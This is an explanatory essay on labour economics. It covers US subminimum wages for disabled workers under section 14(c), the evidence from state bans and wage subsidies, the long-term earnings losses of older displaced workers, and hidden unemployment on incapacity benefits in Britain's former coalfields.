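Section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 lets employers pay some disabled workers less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The employer needs a certificate from the Department of Labor, and the worker's disability must reduce what they can produce in that job. About 90% of these workers have intellectual or developmental disabilities (Kakara, Bair and Venkataramani, 2024, *Repeal of Subminimum Wages and Social Determinants of Health*). Most do repetitive tasks, such as folding boxes or sorting recycling, in sheltered workshops, which are separate from ordinary workplaces.

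The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #39B* (2009) explains how to calculate the wage. The employer finds out what nearby firms, normally at least three, pay experienced workers without disabilities for the same work. It then measures how much such a worker produces in an hour and how much the disabled worker produces. The rule is

**wage ≥ prevailing wage × (disabled worker's output ÷ experienced worker's output).**

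Suppose experienced workers fold 40 boxes an hour and earn $12. A disabled worker who folds 10 an hour is 25% as productive, so the employer must pay at least $3 an hour. The employer must review hourly workers' wages every six months and the prevailing wage every year.

Paying both workers 30 cents a box doesn't make them equally profitable to employ. Suppose each costs $6 an hour on top of wages, as A and B did, and a folded box is worth 45 cents. The experienced worker brings in $18 an hour and costs $18, so the employer breaks even. The disabled worker brings in $4.50 and costs $9. Even if the disabled worker were paid nothing, the employer would lose $1.50 an hour.

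This may be why ordinary firms rarely use section 14(c). Community rehabilitation programmes, which also provide disabled people with training and other services, hold the vast majority of certificates. In *The labor market effects of subminimum wage elimination* (2026), Yin, Seo and Vu attribute differences between states in the number of subminimum-wage jobs mainly to Medicaid rules, past investment in workshops and how state agencies organise their services. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, also pays for many disability services.

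### A shrinking programme that is still legal

The number of people working under section 14(c) has fallen by more than 90% since 2001. The figures below come from the Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025), Yin and colleagues, and the Department of Labor's *Annual Report to Authorizing and Appropriations Committees*, except those for 2026, which come from Walsh's count of the official list in *Cotton bill would drop pre-employment requirements for young adults* (2026). Employers report the numbers themselves.

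| Year | Workers paid under section 14(c) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 424,000 |
| 2015 | 201,906 |
| 2024 | 40,579 |
| October 2025 | 35,534 |
| June 2026 | about 31,270 |

About 49% of these workers earned $3.50 an hour or less and roughly 10% earned $1 or less, according to Disability Scoop's *Feds Seek To End Subminimum Wage Program For Those With Disabilities* (2024), which cites certificates valid between October 2023 and March 2024. The prevailing wage in the formula cannot be lower than the minimum wage, so an employer who follows the rules and pays $3.50 must have rated the worker as at most 48% as productive as an experienced one. A wage of $1 implies a rating of at most 14%.

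In December 2024 the Department of Labor proposed to stop issuing new certificates and to end existing ones within three years. It argued that disabled people no longer needed subminimum wages to find work. After receiving more than 17,000 comments, the department withdrew the proposal in July 2025, mainly because it concluded that only Congress could end the programme. Under the Act, the department "shall" provide for certificates to the extent necessary to protect job opportunities.

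Section 14(c) therefore remains federal law, although by January 2025, 16 states had passed laws to end its use. People aged 24 or younger must go through career counselling and other services before they can take a subminimum-wage job. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, with no cosponsors, to drop those requirements for adults.

### What happened when states banned subminimum pay

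If the wage floor keeps people with low productivity out of work, some of them should lose their jobs when a state bans subminimum pay. Kakara and colleagues looked for this effect in New Hampshire, which passed its ban in 2015, and Maryland, which passed one in 2016. They used census survey data from 2010 to 2019 on people aged 18 to 45 who had serious difficulty remembering, concentrating or making decisions. They compared each state with a weighted average of states that still allowed subminimum pay, choosing the weights so that employment in both had followed the same trend before the ban.

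In New Hampshire, employment started at about 32% and rose by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. In Maryland, the estimated rise was 1 point, but the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise.

Neither state provides a good test, however. New Hampshire had no workers left under section 14(c) when it passed the ban, so the ban cannot have raised any subminimum wages or eliminated any subminimum-wage jobs. Kakara and colleagues suggest that the rise may have come from the state's higher spending on training for ordinary jobs, or from publicity about the ban that encouraged families to look for work. The New Hampshire sample was also small, at 880 people in the five years before the ban. Maryland gave existing workshops until October 2020 to comply and still had 1,513 subminimum-wage workers in April 2019, so the study ended before the ban had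 taken full effect.

Yin and colleagues studied 15 states with data up to 2024, when the ban had not yet fully taken effect in four of them. Within two years of a ban, the number of workers under section 14(c) fell by about 2,000 per state on average. Employment among disabled people did not fall. One method showed a rise of 6 percentage points, but the year-by-year estimates were too imprecise to confirm it.

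Most of the 2,000 could have lost their jobs without these results showing it. An average state has about 350,000 disabled people of working age, so if all 2,000 stopped working, the employment rate would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. The estimated rise of 6 points had a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is too wide to detect so small a fall. It is also implausible that the bans caused a 6-point rise, because that would mean about 21,000 extra disabled workers in an average state, ten times as many as had left subminimum-wage jobs.

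The most direct evidence comes from tracking former subminimum-wage workers in Colorado and Oregon. *Subminimum Wage Program* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports on about 2,000 workers the states could track, mainly people who used certain Medicaid services. Fewer than half moved into employment. The rest were in Medicaid programmes that build social skills or serve similar purposes. The phase-outs overlapped with the pandemic, so the bans may not be the only reason these people were not employed. But for many of them the alternative to a subminimum wage was no paid work, even though the average effect across a state was too small to detect.

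### Evidence from ordinary minimum wages

Most disabled people work for employers without a certificate, so increases in the ordinary minimum wage are another way to test the effect of a wage floor. In *Divergent Paths*, Clemens, Gentry and Meer (2025) compared states that raised their minimum wage a lot during the 2010s with states that did not. To identify people with severe disabilities, they used veterans' official disability ratings to predict the severity of other people's disabilities.

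Large increases in state minimum wages reduced the employment rate of people with severe disabilities by 2.1 percentage points relative to people without disabilities. Only 35.5% of the severely disabled group had jobs beforehand, so the drop equals about 6% of their employment. The researchers found no such effect for people with milder disabilities, or when increases were small. *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment of Young Adults*, which covers 2008 to 2023, also found that higher minimum wages reduced employment among people with cognitive disabilities, especially those with less education, but not among people with physical disabilities.

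*Do Wage Floors Increase Employment Risk for Workers with Disabilities?* (O'Neill, Manandhar and Kruse, 2026) used the same national survey but found little evidence that minimum wage rises between 2010 and 2023 reduced disabled people's employment, even among those with more severe disabilities. Many of its estimates were imprecise, but they generally ruled out large losses. It also found no sign that state bans on subminimum pay reduced employment. By contrast, a 2024 study by Sun, which Clemens and colleagues cite, found that such bans reduced the employment of people with severe cognitive disabilities relative to others.

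The studies cover different years and identify severe disability differently, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Data up to 2023 include the rise of remote work, which increased employment among disabled people for reasons that had little to do with wages. The evidence is consistent with a wage floor that keeps some people with severe disabilities out of work and has little effect on most others. Even the most pessimistic estimate of the effect is small compared with the employment gap between disabled people and others.

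### The dispute over subminimum pay

Many disability advocates are more concerned about unequal treatment than about the effect on employment. A worker without a disability who folds only 10 boxes an hour is entitled to the full minimum wage for as long as the employer keeps them on, because Section 14(c) allows a lower wage only when a disability is the reason for the slow work. The National Council on Disability's *DOL requests public comment on proposed rule ending 14(c)* (2024) calls this wage discrimination. In a letter to the Labor Secretary published by the Office of Senator Fetterman (2025), the signatories argue that the programme denies disabled people their right to equal opportunity.

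Advocates also doubt that the workshops prepare people for other jobs. The US Commission on Civil Rights found in 2020 that workers were not getting the support they needed to move to other jobs, and called the system "rife with abuse" (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). An employer who can pay for output alone has less reason to train a slow worker or improve their equipment, so measured productivity may depend as much on the workshop's training and equipment as on the worker's ability. Some employers have also broken the rules, and GAO found $15 million in unpaid wages.

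Families and providers who defend the programme reply that for some people the realistic alternative is no job. Many commenters told the Department of Labor that a ban could close or shrink the rehabilitation programmes, which offer much more than work, and that disabled people should be free to choose. Parents quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also worried about lost opportunities. Jennifer Lewis, who runs a provider in Texarkana, Arkansas, told Walsh that some families prefer a workshop partly because higher earnings can endanger their Medicaid support.

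The two sides disagree most about what a particular worker would do without the workshop. The GAO figures partly support both, since many former workers found jobs but more than half did not. The money at stake is often small. Working 20 hours a week at $3.50 an hour brings in $70. A family may value the supervision, company and routine more than the wage, but programs can provide those without treating the person as an employee. Advocates could therefore accept that some people would lose their jobs and still want a ban, if the state paid for something better to replace the workshop.

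### Subsidies that leave the worker's pay intact

A wage subsidy reduces what the employer pays without reducing what the worker gets. In the first example of comparative advantage, B produced $12 an hour and cost $6 to employ, which left $6 for wages, so no employer could afford the minimum wage of $7.25. If the government paid half of that wage, the employer would pay about $3.63, well under $6. A subminimum wage of $3.63 would cost the employer the same, but B might refuse it.

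Denmark introduced a large scheme of this kind, called flex-jobs, in 1998 for people whose capacity to work was permanently reduced but not gone. They received ordinary pay, and a public subsidy covered up to two thirds of the minimum wage in the relevant collective agreement, depending on how much their capacity was reduced. The subsidy could continue for as long as the person needed it.

Datta Gupta and Larsen (2010), in *Evaluating Labour Market Effects of Wage Subsidies for the Disabled*, compared a subsidy scheme's target group with closely matched people who did not qualify, before and after the scheme began. They estimated that it raised the target group's employment by 33 percentage points, from 44%, but found no clear effect on how many people left work for a disability pension. The very large employment estimate assumes that employment in the two groups would otherwise have followed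 similar trends. Even a much smaller effect would exceed any that researchers have found from changing the wage floor.

Yin and colleagues also describe Swedish subsidies for disabled workers as successful and recommend similar ones for the United States. The main drawback is the cost. The government has to pay a permanent subsidy for as long as the job lasts, and some of the money goes to employers who would have hired or kept the worker anyway.

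Subsidies of this size would still not reach everyone. The worker who folds 10 boxes an hour produces $1.50 an hour less than it costs to employ them, even before wages. At the minimum wage of $7.25, the employer would need a subsidy of $8.75 an hour to break even, which is more than the wage itself. The employer has to find a cheaper way to supervise this worker or give them a different job.

### Finding a suitable job and supporting the worker

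Individual Placement and Support (IPS) is a method for helping people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia, into ordinary jobs. Older services usually trained people first, often in a workshop, and looked for a job when staff considered them ready. IPS reverses the order:

1. Anyone who wants to work can join, whatever their diagnosis or work history.
2. An employment specialist who works alongside the person's mental health team asks what kind of job they want and explains how earnings would affect their benefits.
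3. The search starts within weeks, and the specialist approaches local employers directly.
4. Once the person has a job at ordinary pay, the specialist keeps helping both worker and employer for as long as necessary.

*Supported employment for people with severe mental illness* (Modini, Tan and colleagues, 2016) pooled 17 randomised trials of IPS and found that people who received it were 2.4 times as likely to get an ordinary job as people who received other vocational services.

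In *The effectiveness of supported employment for people with severe mental illness*, Burns, Catty and colleagues (2007) assigned 312 people in six European cities to IPS or to the usual services. Over 18 months, 55% of the IPS group worked for at least a day, compared with 28% of the others. Even with IPS, 45% did not work even one day. IPS also worked less well where local unemployment was high, which suggests that a good match cannot fully make up for a shortage of jobs.

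These trials recruited people who wanted a job. That limits how far the results apply to the millions of disabled Americans outside the labour force, few of whom tell interviewers they want one.

Project SEARCH, which began at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, does something similar for young people with disabilities. Students spend their last year of school at a large workplace, often a hospital, where they do several internships with a teacher and job coaches on site. The employer can watch them work before deciding whether to hire them, and the coaches can break a job into steps or rearrange it.

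Wehman, Schall and colleagues (2014), in *Competitive employment for youth with autism spectrum disorders*, tested a version with extra support for autistic students. They randomly assigned 40 people aged 18 to 21 to the programme or to their usual schooling. Of the 24 in the programme, 21 (87.5%) got jobs, compared with 1 of the 16 others (6.25%). The jobs paid more than the minimum wage. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, but with so few participants, the true effect could be considerably smaller. A hospital willing to host the programme may also be more open to hiring its graduates than a typical employer.

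The box-folding example shows how this kind of help can create a job at ordinary pay. Suppose a coach finds a simpler way to lay out the work, and the person's output rises from 10 boxes an hour to 20, which are worth $9. If the public service also pays for the coaching, and the employer's cost falls from $6 an hour to $1.50, the employer can pay $7.50, just above the minimum wage. Part of that cost has only moved from the employer to the taxpayer, but the extra 10 boxes an hour are a real gain, and coaching often becomes less intensive as the person learns the job.

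### Whether a lower wage is enough

The wage floor does not seem to be the main obstacle to hiring disabled people, since employers hire few of them at $3 or $4 an hour even in states that allow it. Only about 31,270 people in the whole country had subminimum-wage jobs in June 2026, while about 10 million disabled people of working age were outside the labour force. Yin and colleagues found that the number of these jobs was falling even in states that had not restricted the programme. This is an imperfect test, because the certificates employers need require time studies and paperwork, and public policy has increasingly favoured ordinary jobs. Employers would probably make more use of a simple right to pay less.

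The losses Clemens and colleagues found suggest that a lower wage would create jobs for some people with severe disabilities. For others, like the worker who folds 10 boxes an hour, no positive wage would be low enough. People who found work through IPS or Project SEARCH also faced obstacles other than wages. They took jobs at ordinary pay, while many people in the comparison groups, which were just as capable on average, remained out of work.

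## Older workers who lose long-held jobs

Older workers who lose long-held jobs were paid for their work until then, often for decades. Their ability to do work worth a wage is therefore much less in doubt than that of many disabled people outside the labour force. Yet a large minority of those over 55 do not return to work, and many who do earn less than before.

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. The US government surveys displaced workers every two years. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in 2021–23, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

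The share of displaced workers with a new job falls steeply with age. The table compares the latest survey with those of January 2024 and January 2004. The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), and the 2004 figures come from its *Displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

| Age | Working again, January 2004 | January 2024 | January 2026 |
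|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| 55–64 | 55.5% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 23.8% | 34.4% | 38.6% |

People over 65 have become much more likely to go back to work, but the rate for those aged 55 to 64 is almost the same as it was 22 years ago. That rate fluctuates, partly because few of the about 60,000 households in the survey include an older displaced worker. It was about 9 percentage points higher in January 2022 than in January 2024.

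### A new job and the old pay

Pay changed more than employment between the last two surveys. Among people of all ages who had lost a full-time job and were working full-time again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. Wages in general rose quickly in 2021–23, which probably made it easier to match an old wage, so the lower share may partly be a return to normal.

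It also leaves out everyone who is still jobless or has only part-time work. About 1.9 million people who had lost full-time jobs were working again, 1.6 million of them full-time. If people who lost full-time jobs found work at the same rate as other displaced workers, about 2.9 million had lost such jobs in total. Only about 0.8 million of these, a little over a quarter, were back in full-time work at their old pay or better.

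A survey taken on a single date doesn't show clearly how people recover, because some have had longer than others to find work. Someone laid off in January 2023 had three years to find a job before the January 2026 interview, while someone laid off in December 2025 had a few weeks. In *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, Farber (2015) analysed the surveys from 1984 to 2014 and found that people who had lost their jobs two or three years before the interview were 19 to 24 percentage points more likely to be working than similar people who had lost them within the past year. Some of the older workers who had no job in January 2026 will therefore find one.

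Others who had a job in January will lose work again. In January 2010, about 50% of recent job losers were working, but about 56% had held at least one job since their loss. The survey also doesn't show what people would have earned if they had kept their old jobs, which we would need to know to calculate how much the loss cost them.

### Measuring a lasting loss

To estimate what displaced workers would have earned had they kept their jobs, economists follow similar workers who did. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used Pennsylvania payroll records to do this. The figures below are average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for people who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 and for people who stayed with one firm throughout.

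| | Lost job in late 1981 | Kept job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1981 | $20,258 | $25,200 | $4,942 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned less in the 1970s, so the whole gap in 1986 cannot be due to losing their jobs. The estimate is

**loss = gap after the job loss − gap before it,**

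which for 1986 comes to about $5,200 a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss most of this. Between 1981 and 1986 the displaced workers' earnings fell by only $499, because their pay had already dropped before they were laid off, and because the comparison ignores the raises they would otherwise have had.

The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same if nobody had been laid off. That would be wrong if firms mainly dismissed people whose work was getting worse. Jacobson and his co-authors therefore studied only workers who left firms that had shrunk by at least 30%, because individual performance is less likely to be the reason those workers left. In an earlier version, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), they also allowed each worker's pay to follow its own trend, which made the estimated losses slightly larger.

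Workers displaced between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years with their firm still earned, on average, about 25% less than expected five years later. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. Virtually all of them had found stable jobs within a year and a half of the layoff. If the losses continued until retirement at 65, only about a quarter of the total would fall before that point, so most of the loss would come from lower earnings in new jobs, not from unemployment. Manufacturing workers who found a job in exactly the same industry still had earnings losses of 17% after five years, compared with 38% for those who left manufacturing.

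Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied a similar method to national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in the job and lost it in a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, these men lost an average of 1.7 years of their former pay, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. The average loss was 1.4 years of pay for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for men laid off when it was above 8%.

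Surveys that ask people about their old and new pay suggest smaller losses. Farber (2017), in *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss*, found that people who went from one full-time job to another took relatively small pay cuts on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. The two kinds of result are compatible because Farber's figure excludes people who found only part-time work or none, and it doesn't count the raises workers would have received in their old jobs. It also starts from pay on the lost job, which had often already begun to fall. Jacobson and his co-authors calculated that their own estimate would have been nearly 50% smaller if they had known only workers' earnings in the last year before the layoff.

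### Whether older workers lose more

In a study of laid-off workers in Pennsylvania, age made little difference to long-term earnings losses. Five years after the layoff, workers born in the 1930s were earning 26% less than expected, and those born in the 1950s were earning 32% less. This suggests that, among people who returned to work, those in their late forties and early fifties took pay cuts no bigger than younger people did. The study left out people who never again had earnings in the state, about a quarter of the long-serving workers who had left their firms, and it included nobody born before 1930.

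Davis and von Wachter included years without any earnings, and their estimates differ more by age.

| Men's age at job loss | Years of losses counted | Loss in years of former pay | Loss as share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 20 | 2.1 | 9.8% |
| 31–40 | 20 | 1.2 | 7.7% |
| 41–50 | 15 | 1.8 | 15.9% |
| 51–60 | 10 | 1.8 | 24.0% |

The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the first years after a layoff are the worst and weigh more heavily in a ten-year total. Even so, men in their fifties lost more years of pay in ten years than men in their thirties did in twenty. (The youngest men lost many years of pay partly because their former pay was low compared with what they would later have earned.)

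These findings suggest that job loss costs older workers more largely because fewer of them work again. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023), which studied Swedish workers whose workplaces closed, also suggests this. The hardest-hit tenth lost about half their annual earnings in the first year, compared with less than 6% for the least affected tenth, and many of the hardest-hit never found a new job. Looking for older workers in routine jobs was the simplest effective way to identify people who would have large losses.

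### Why finding a job gets harder with age

*Age Differences in Job Displacement, Job Search, and Reemployment*, which used US data from 1996 to 2007, found that displaced men aged 50 to 61 were 39% less likely to find work in any given month than those aged 25 to 34. For women the difference was 18%. If a younger man has a 20% chance of finding a job each month, an older man's chance is about 12%. At those rates, 74% of the younger men and 54% of the older men would have found work after six months. After a year the figures would be 93% and 79%, so the gap would narrow if everyone kept looking.

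Finding work again is hard partly because some skills are valuable only to one employer. For example, a 61-year-old technician who has maintained a paper mill's machines for 25 years might know how each one tends to fail. Suppose that knowledge makes the technician's work worth $45 an hour to the mill, which pays $32, but the work would be worth only $28 an hour to other employers. If employing the technician costs them $8 an hour on top of the wage, they can offer at most $20.

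The technician is as capable as before and still has a comparative advantage in something, but the best available wage has dropped by more than a third. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) supports this explanation, attributing the losses of people displaced in the Great Recession mainly to lower hourly pay. Only 11% of the lost earnings came from losing a job at a firm that paid everyone unusually well, so the likely causes are the loss of skills of this kind and of a job that happened to suit the person. Farber's estimates also fit. Even after he adjusted for age, people who had held the lost job for more than 20 years were 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to be working when surveyed than those who had held it for one to 20 years.

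Retraining could restore some of the lost value, but an older worker has less time to benefit from it. Suppose a course costs $20,000 in fees and lost pay and raises the technician's wage by $2 an hour, or $4,000 a year. With four years left before retiring at 65, the technician would get back only $16,000. A colleague of 38 would get back $108,000 by the same age. Employers also have less time to recover the cost of training an older worker, although younger workers are more likely to leave for another firm before the training has paid off. In Pennsylvania, the youngest workers lost the most pay at first (50%, compared with 36% for the oldest) but recovered more of it. Jacobson and his co-authors suggest that younger workers and their new employers may have been more willing to invest in new skills.

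Older workers may also hold out for higher pay. Someone with a pension, savings or a paid-off house can afford to refuse an offer that a younger person with a mortgage would accept. Among people who found new jobs, those aged 45 to 64 took three to four weeks longer than those in their early twenties, according to Farber. The longer search could mean that they held out for higher pay, received fewer offers, or both.

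Losses also depend on where people live. Workers who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was in a deep slump, were still losing 34% of their former pay five years later. Those who lost their jobs in Philadelphia in 1985, when the market there was much stronger, were losing 19%. A person whose spouse has a job nearby, or whose house has lost value because the main employer closed, can't easily move to a better market. But displaced workers who moved within Pennsylvania had slightly larger losses than average. The study could not follow those who left the state, who may have done better.

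### Age discrimination

Employers may also turn down older applicants because of their age. For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 fictitious applications for jobs in administration, sales, security and cleaning, from applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Many earlier experiments had given older applicants the same short work history as younger ones, which could make a 65-year-old look as if they had something to hide, so the three researchers gave some of the older applicants experience that matched their age.

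Among women applying for administrative jobs, employers called back 14.4% of those aged about 30, 10.3% of those aged about 50 and 7.6% of those aged about 65. At those rates, the oldest women would need around 13 applications to get one callback, compared with seven for the youngest. In sales, the oldest women received 36% fewer callbacks than the youngest women, and the oldest men received 30% fewer than the youngest men. After the researchers corrected for possible biases in the method, the evidence of age discrimination remained strong for women but was much weaker for men.

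*Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2015) also found that employers were less likely to call back women aged 50 or over. How long an applicant had been unemployed made no difference, but having taken a stopgap job reduced the chance of a callback. An older worker who refuses a job well below their old one may therefore be protecting their chances of getting a better job.

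Discrimination is unlikely to be the main reason older men do not return to work. The experiments found the strongest evidence of discrimination against women, but age reduced men's chances of finding a job about twice as much as it reduced women's. The comparison is rough, because the experiments covered only a few occupations and some of the applicants were older than the displaced workers. Callbacks also don't measure what happens at the interview, where age is harder to hide.

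Cost explains some of employers' reluctance to hire older people. The Congressional Research Service's *Older Displaced Workers in the Context of an Aging and Slowly Growing Population* gives health insurance as an example of a factor employers may lawfully consider. If insuring the technician costs another employer $2 an hour more than insuring a younger worker, the highest wage it can offer falls from $20 to $18. An employer may also worry that a 61-year-old will retire soon after it has paid for recruiting and training, although a 25-year-old may not stay any longer.

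### How much of it is retirement

Most older displaced workers without a job are not looking for one. In January 2024, 28.6% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had left the labour force, compared with 8.8% of those aged 25 to 54. Almost identical shares of the two groups were unemployed (16.1% and 16.7%), so the older group's lower employment in that survey was due entirely to people leaving the labour force.

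Farber's estimates cover 30 years of surveys and adjust for education, sex, race, length of service and time since the job loss. Displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be working than those aged 35 to 44, and about 13 points more likely to be out of the labour force. People who had stopped looking for work accounted for roughly four fifths of the age gap in employment, and people still searching accounted for the rest.

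Some of them surely wanted to retire. People who had spent more than 20 years in the lost job, and so were likely to have better pensions, were at least 7 percentage points more likely to leave the labour force than those with shorter service. The share of all job losers who left the labour force was close to 10% in both good and bad years. If a shortage of jobs were pushing many people out, that share should have risen in recessions. But most job losers are under 55, so the overall share could hide a change among older ones. Recessions also shrink people's savings, which may keep some would-be retirees looking for work.

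Most of these people probably would not have retired anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that older workers who lose their jobs have lower employment than older people who did not lose theirs, and that the gap lasts a long time. Davis and von Wachter's estimates also allow for ordinary retirement, because the men in their comparison group had to stay with their employer for only the first few years and could retire after that. Men who lost their jobs in their fifties still earned 24% less than expected over ten years.

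The choice can also change quickly. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share out of the labour force fell from 36.6% in January 2024 to 19.6% in January 2026. A fixed preference for retirement would not produce a 17-point drop in two years, although each figure probably comes from fewer than 200 interviews, so the true change may be much smaller.

In 2026, the re-employment rate was about 16 percentage points lower for people aged 55 to 64 than for those aged 25 to 54. Assuming Farber's proportions still hold, obstacles to finding work would explain only about 3 of those points if all the extra departures from the labor force among older people were retirements by choice, and all 16 if none were. Evidence that job loss brings retirement forward suggests that obstacles explain well over 3 points, but no study cited here precisely separates their effect from that of voluntary retirement.

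When older workers retire after losing a job, it can be hard to tell whether they no longer want to work or could not find a job that paid enough. Suppose a paper mill closes, and an older technician who earned $32 an hour there is offered $20 elsewhere. The technician would happily have stayed at the mill, but has a pension available and will not work for less than $22, so turns down the offer and retires. If an interviewer asks, the technician may truthfully say that they do not want a job. A 38-year-old colleague with the same skills and no pension takes the job at $20. A survey would count the colleague as re-employed with a pay cut of 37.5%, and the technician as out of the labour force, although both lost a job paying $32 an hour.

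## Britain's former coalfields

When Britain's coal mines closed, whole towns were put in the paper-mill technician's position at once. Many of the men who stopped working were soon no longer counted as unemployed, because they moved onto benefits for people too ill to work.

In 1913 Britain had 1.1 million miners. The industry shrank over the rest of the century, but in 1980 it still employed 237,000 people. In 1984–85 miners went on strike for a year to prevent pit closures. They lost, and almost all the remaining mines then closed. The last substantial deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, shut in December 2015, according to Fothergill, Gore and Leather's *The State of the Coalfields 2024*. One large mine was still working in 2026, with about 250 staff, according to Coal Action Network's *UK coal mining and use*.

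Mines have to be where the coal is, so the losses were concentrated in a few places. Many pit villages were far from any city and had almost no other employers. Easington in County Durham, which now has 7,650 residents, lost a colliery with more than 2,000 workers in 1991. Maerdy in South Wales lost its pit in 1990, and Grimethorpe in Yorkshire in 1993. Researchers usually define the former coalfields as areas where at least 10% of working men had jobs in coal in 1981. About 5.7 million people live there today, most of them in Yorkshire, South Wales, Durham, Lancashire and Nottinghamshire.

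The miners lost far more than most displaced workers. A year after losing their jobs, they earned 80% to 90% less than similar manual workers in manufacturing, Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022) found in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (comparison group described in FREE Policy Briefs, *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*, 2022). Miners who found other work took a 40% wage cut, which implies that the miners as a group were doing only about a sixth to a third as much paid work as before. After 15 years, their earnings were still well below the comparison group's. Their total loss was four to six years of former pay, compared with 2.8 years for American men laid off in times of high unemployment.

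### Accounting for the lost jobs

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University drew up labour-market accounts to find out how the coalfields adjusted. The idea is that every lost job must correspond to a change somewhere else. If the working-age population would otherwise have stayed the same, then

**jobs lost in coal = new local jobs + extra commuting out + migration out + extra recorded unemployment + withdrawal from the labour force.**

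Suppose a district loses 1,000 mining jobs. Other local employers add 300 jobs, 150 more men commute to work elsewhere, 200 move away, and the number of unemployed men rises by 50. The remaining 300 must have left the labour force. The unemployment figures would include only 50 of the additional 350 men without work.

The main response to job loss in the coalfields was for men to withdraw from the labour market into "permanent sickness", according to the research summarised in *Changes in the profile of men claiming Incapacity Benefit*. *Welfare reform and recession* describes how job losses in Britain's industrial areas in the 1980s first raised unemployment and then, over several years, the number of men claiming invalidity benefits. These benefits often paid a little more than unemployment benefits, and claimants did not have to look for work or sign on every fortnight.

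Men had held almost all the coal jobs, as Beatty notes in *Two Become One*. Employers in the coalfields created more jobs for women in the same years, but these went mainly to women who had been outside the labour force, so they did little to get former miners back to work.

Some of the people who ended up on incapacity benefits had not lost jobs in the mines. For example, a healthy ex-miner might become a delivery driver, taking a job that could otherwise have gone to a man with a bad back, who then finds no work and claims the benefit. Fothergill and colleagues describe joblessness spreading in this way to the less healthy, and later to women. That helps explain why claims stayed high after the miners had retired.

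### Estimating hidden unemployment

Across Britain, the number of people on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. To estimate how many would have had jobs in a stronger economy, Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022), in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, compared each district with a prosperous part of southern England:

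1. They calculated the share of working-age people who claimed incapacity benefits in seven southern counties, including Surrey and Oxfordshire, where they considered the economy to be at full employment.
2. They compared each district's death rate, adjusted for age, with the death rate in those counties, as a guide to how much more disabling illness the district had.
3. They multiplied the southern claim rate by the ratio of the two death rates. The result is the district's benchmark, the claim rate they would expect there at full employment.
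4. They counted any claimants above the benchmark as hidden unemployed.

If 4% of people claimed in the southern counties and a district's death rate was 20% higher, its benchmark would be 4.8%, or 2,400 expected claimants among 50,000 working-age people. If 5,000 people claimed, the extra 2,600 would count as hidden unemployed.

Blaenau Gwent, a former mining and steel district in South Wales, had the highest claim rate in Britain in 2021, at 13.3%. The published figures imply that it had about 44,000 working-age residents and 5,800 claimants. Beatty and colleagues counted 3,500 of them as hidden unemployed. The other 2,300 or so, just over 5% of the working-age population, would have claimed even at full employment. Another 1,890 residents were on unemployment benefits. Including the hidden group raises unemployment from about 4% of the working-age population to 12.2%.

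In Great Britain as a whole, an estimated 790,000 people were hidden unemployed, about 30% of the 2.57 million on incapacity benefits. The hidden unemployed and the 1.55 million people on unemployment benefits together made up 5.8% of the working-age population. The official survey-based figure for unemployment was 1.31 million.

### Were the claimants too ill to work?

Mining damages people's health, so many claimants may have been unable to work. Beatty and colleagues accept that the illnesses are real and do not accuse claimants of fraud, but they argue that employers with many applicants choose the healthiest, so a person with a bad back may have a job in Surrey but not in Blaenau Gwent. *Women are pushed out of jobs and on to incapacity benefits*, in HR Magazine, describes a survey of claimants in which almost all had a health problem or disability, but only a minority said they could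 not do any work in any circumstances. About 60% had no formal qualifications, and most had previously done low-grade manual work.

Death rates may not measure disabling illness well enough, because conditions such as arthritis or depression can end a career without shortening a life by much. Beatty and colleagues acknowledge that death rates are only a proxy, but they prefer them to surveys of people's own health, because being on a sickness benefit may affect the answers. The method may also overstate hidden unemployment in districts with an older workforce, including many former coalfields. Older workers are more likely to claim, but the method removes the effect of age from the death rates and does not add it back to the expected number of claims.

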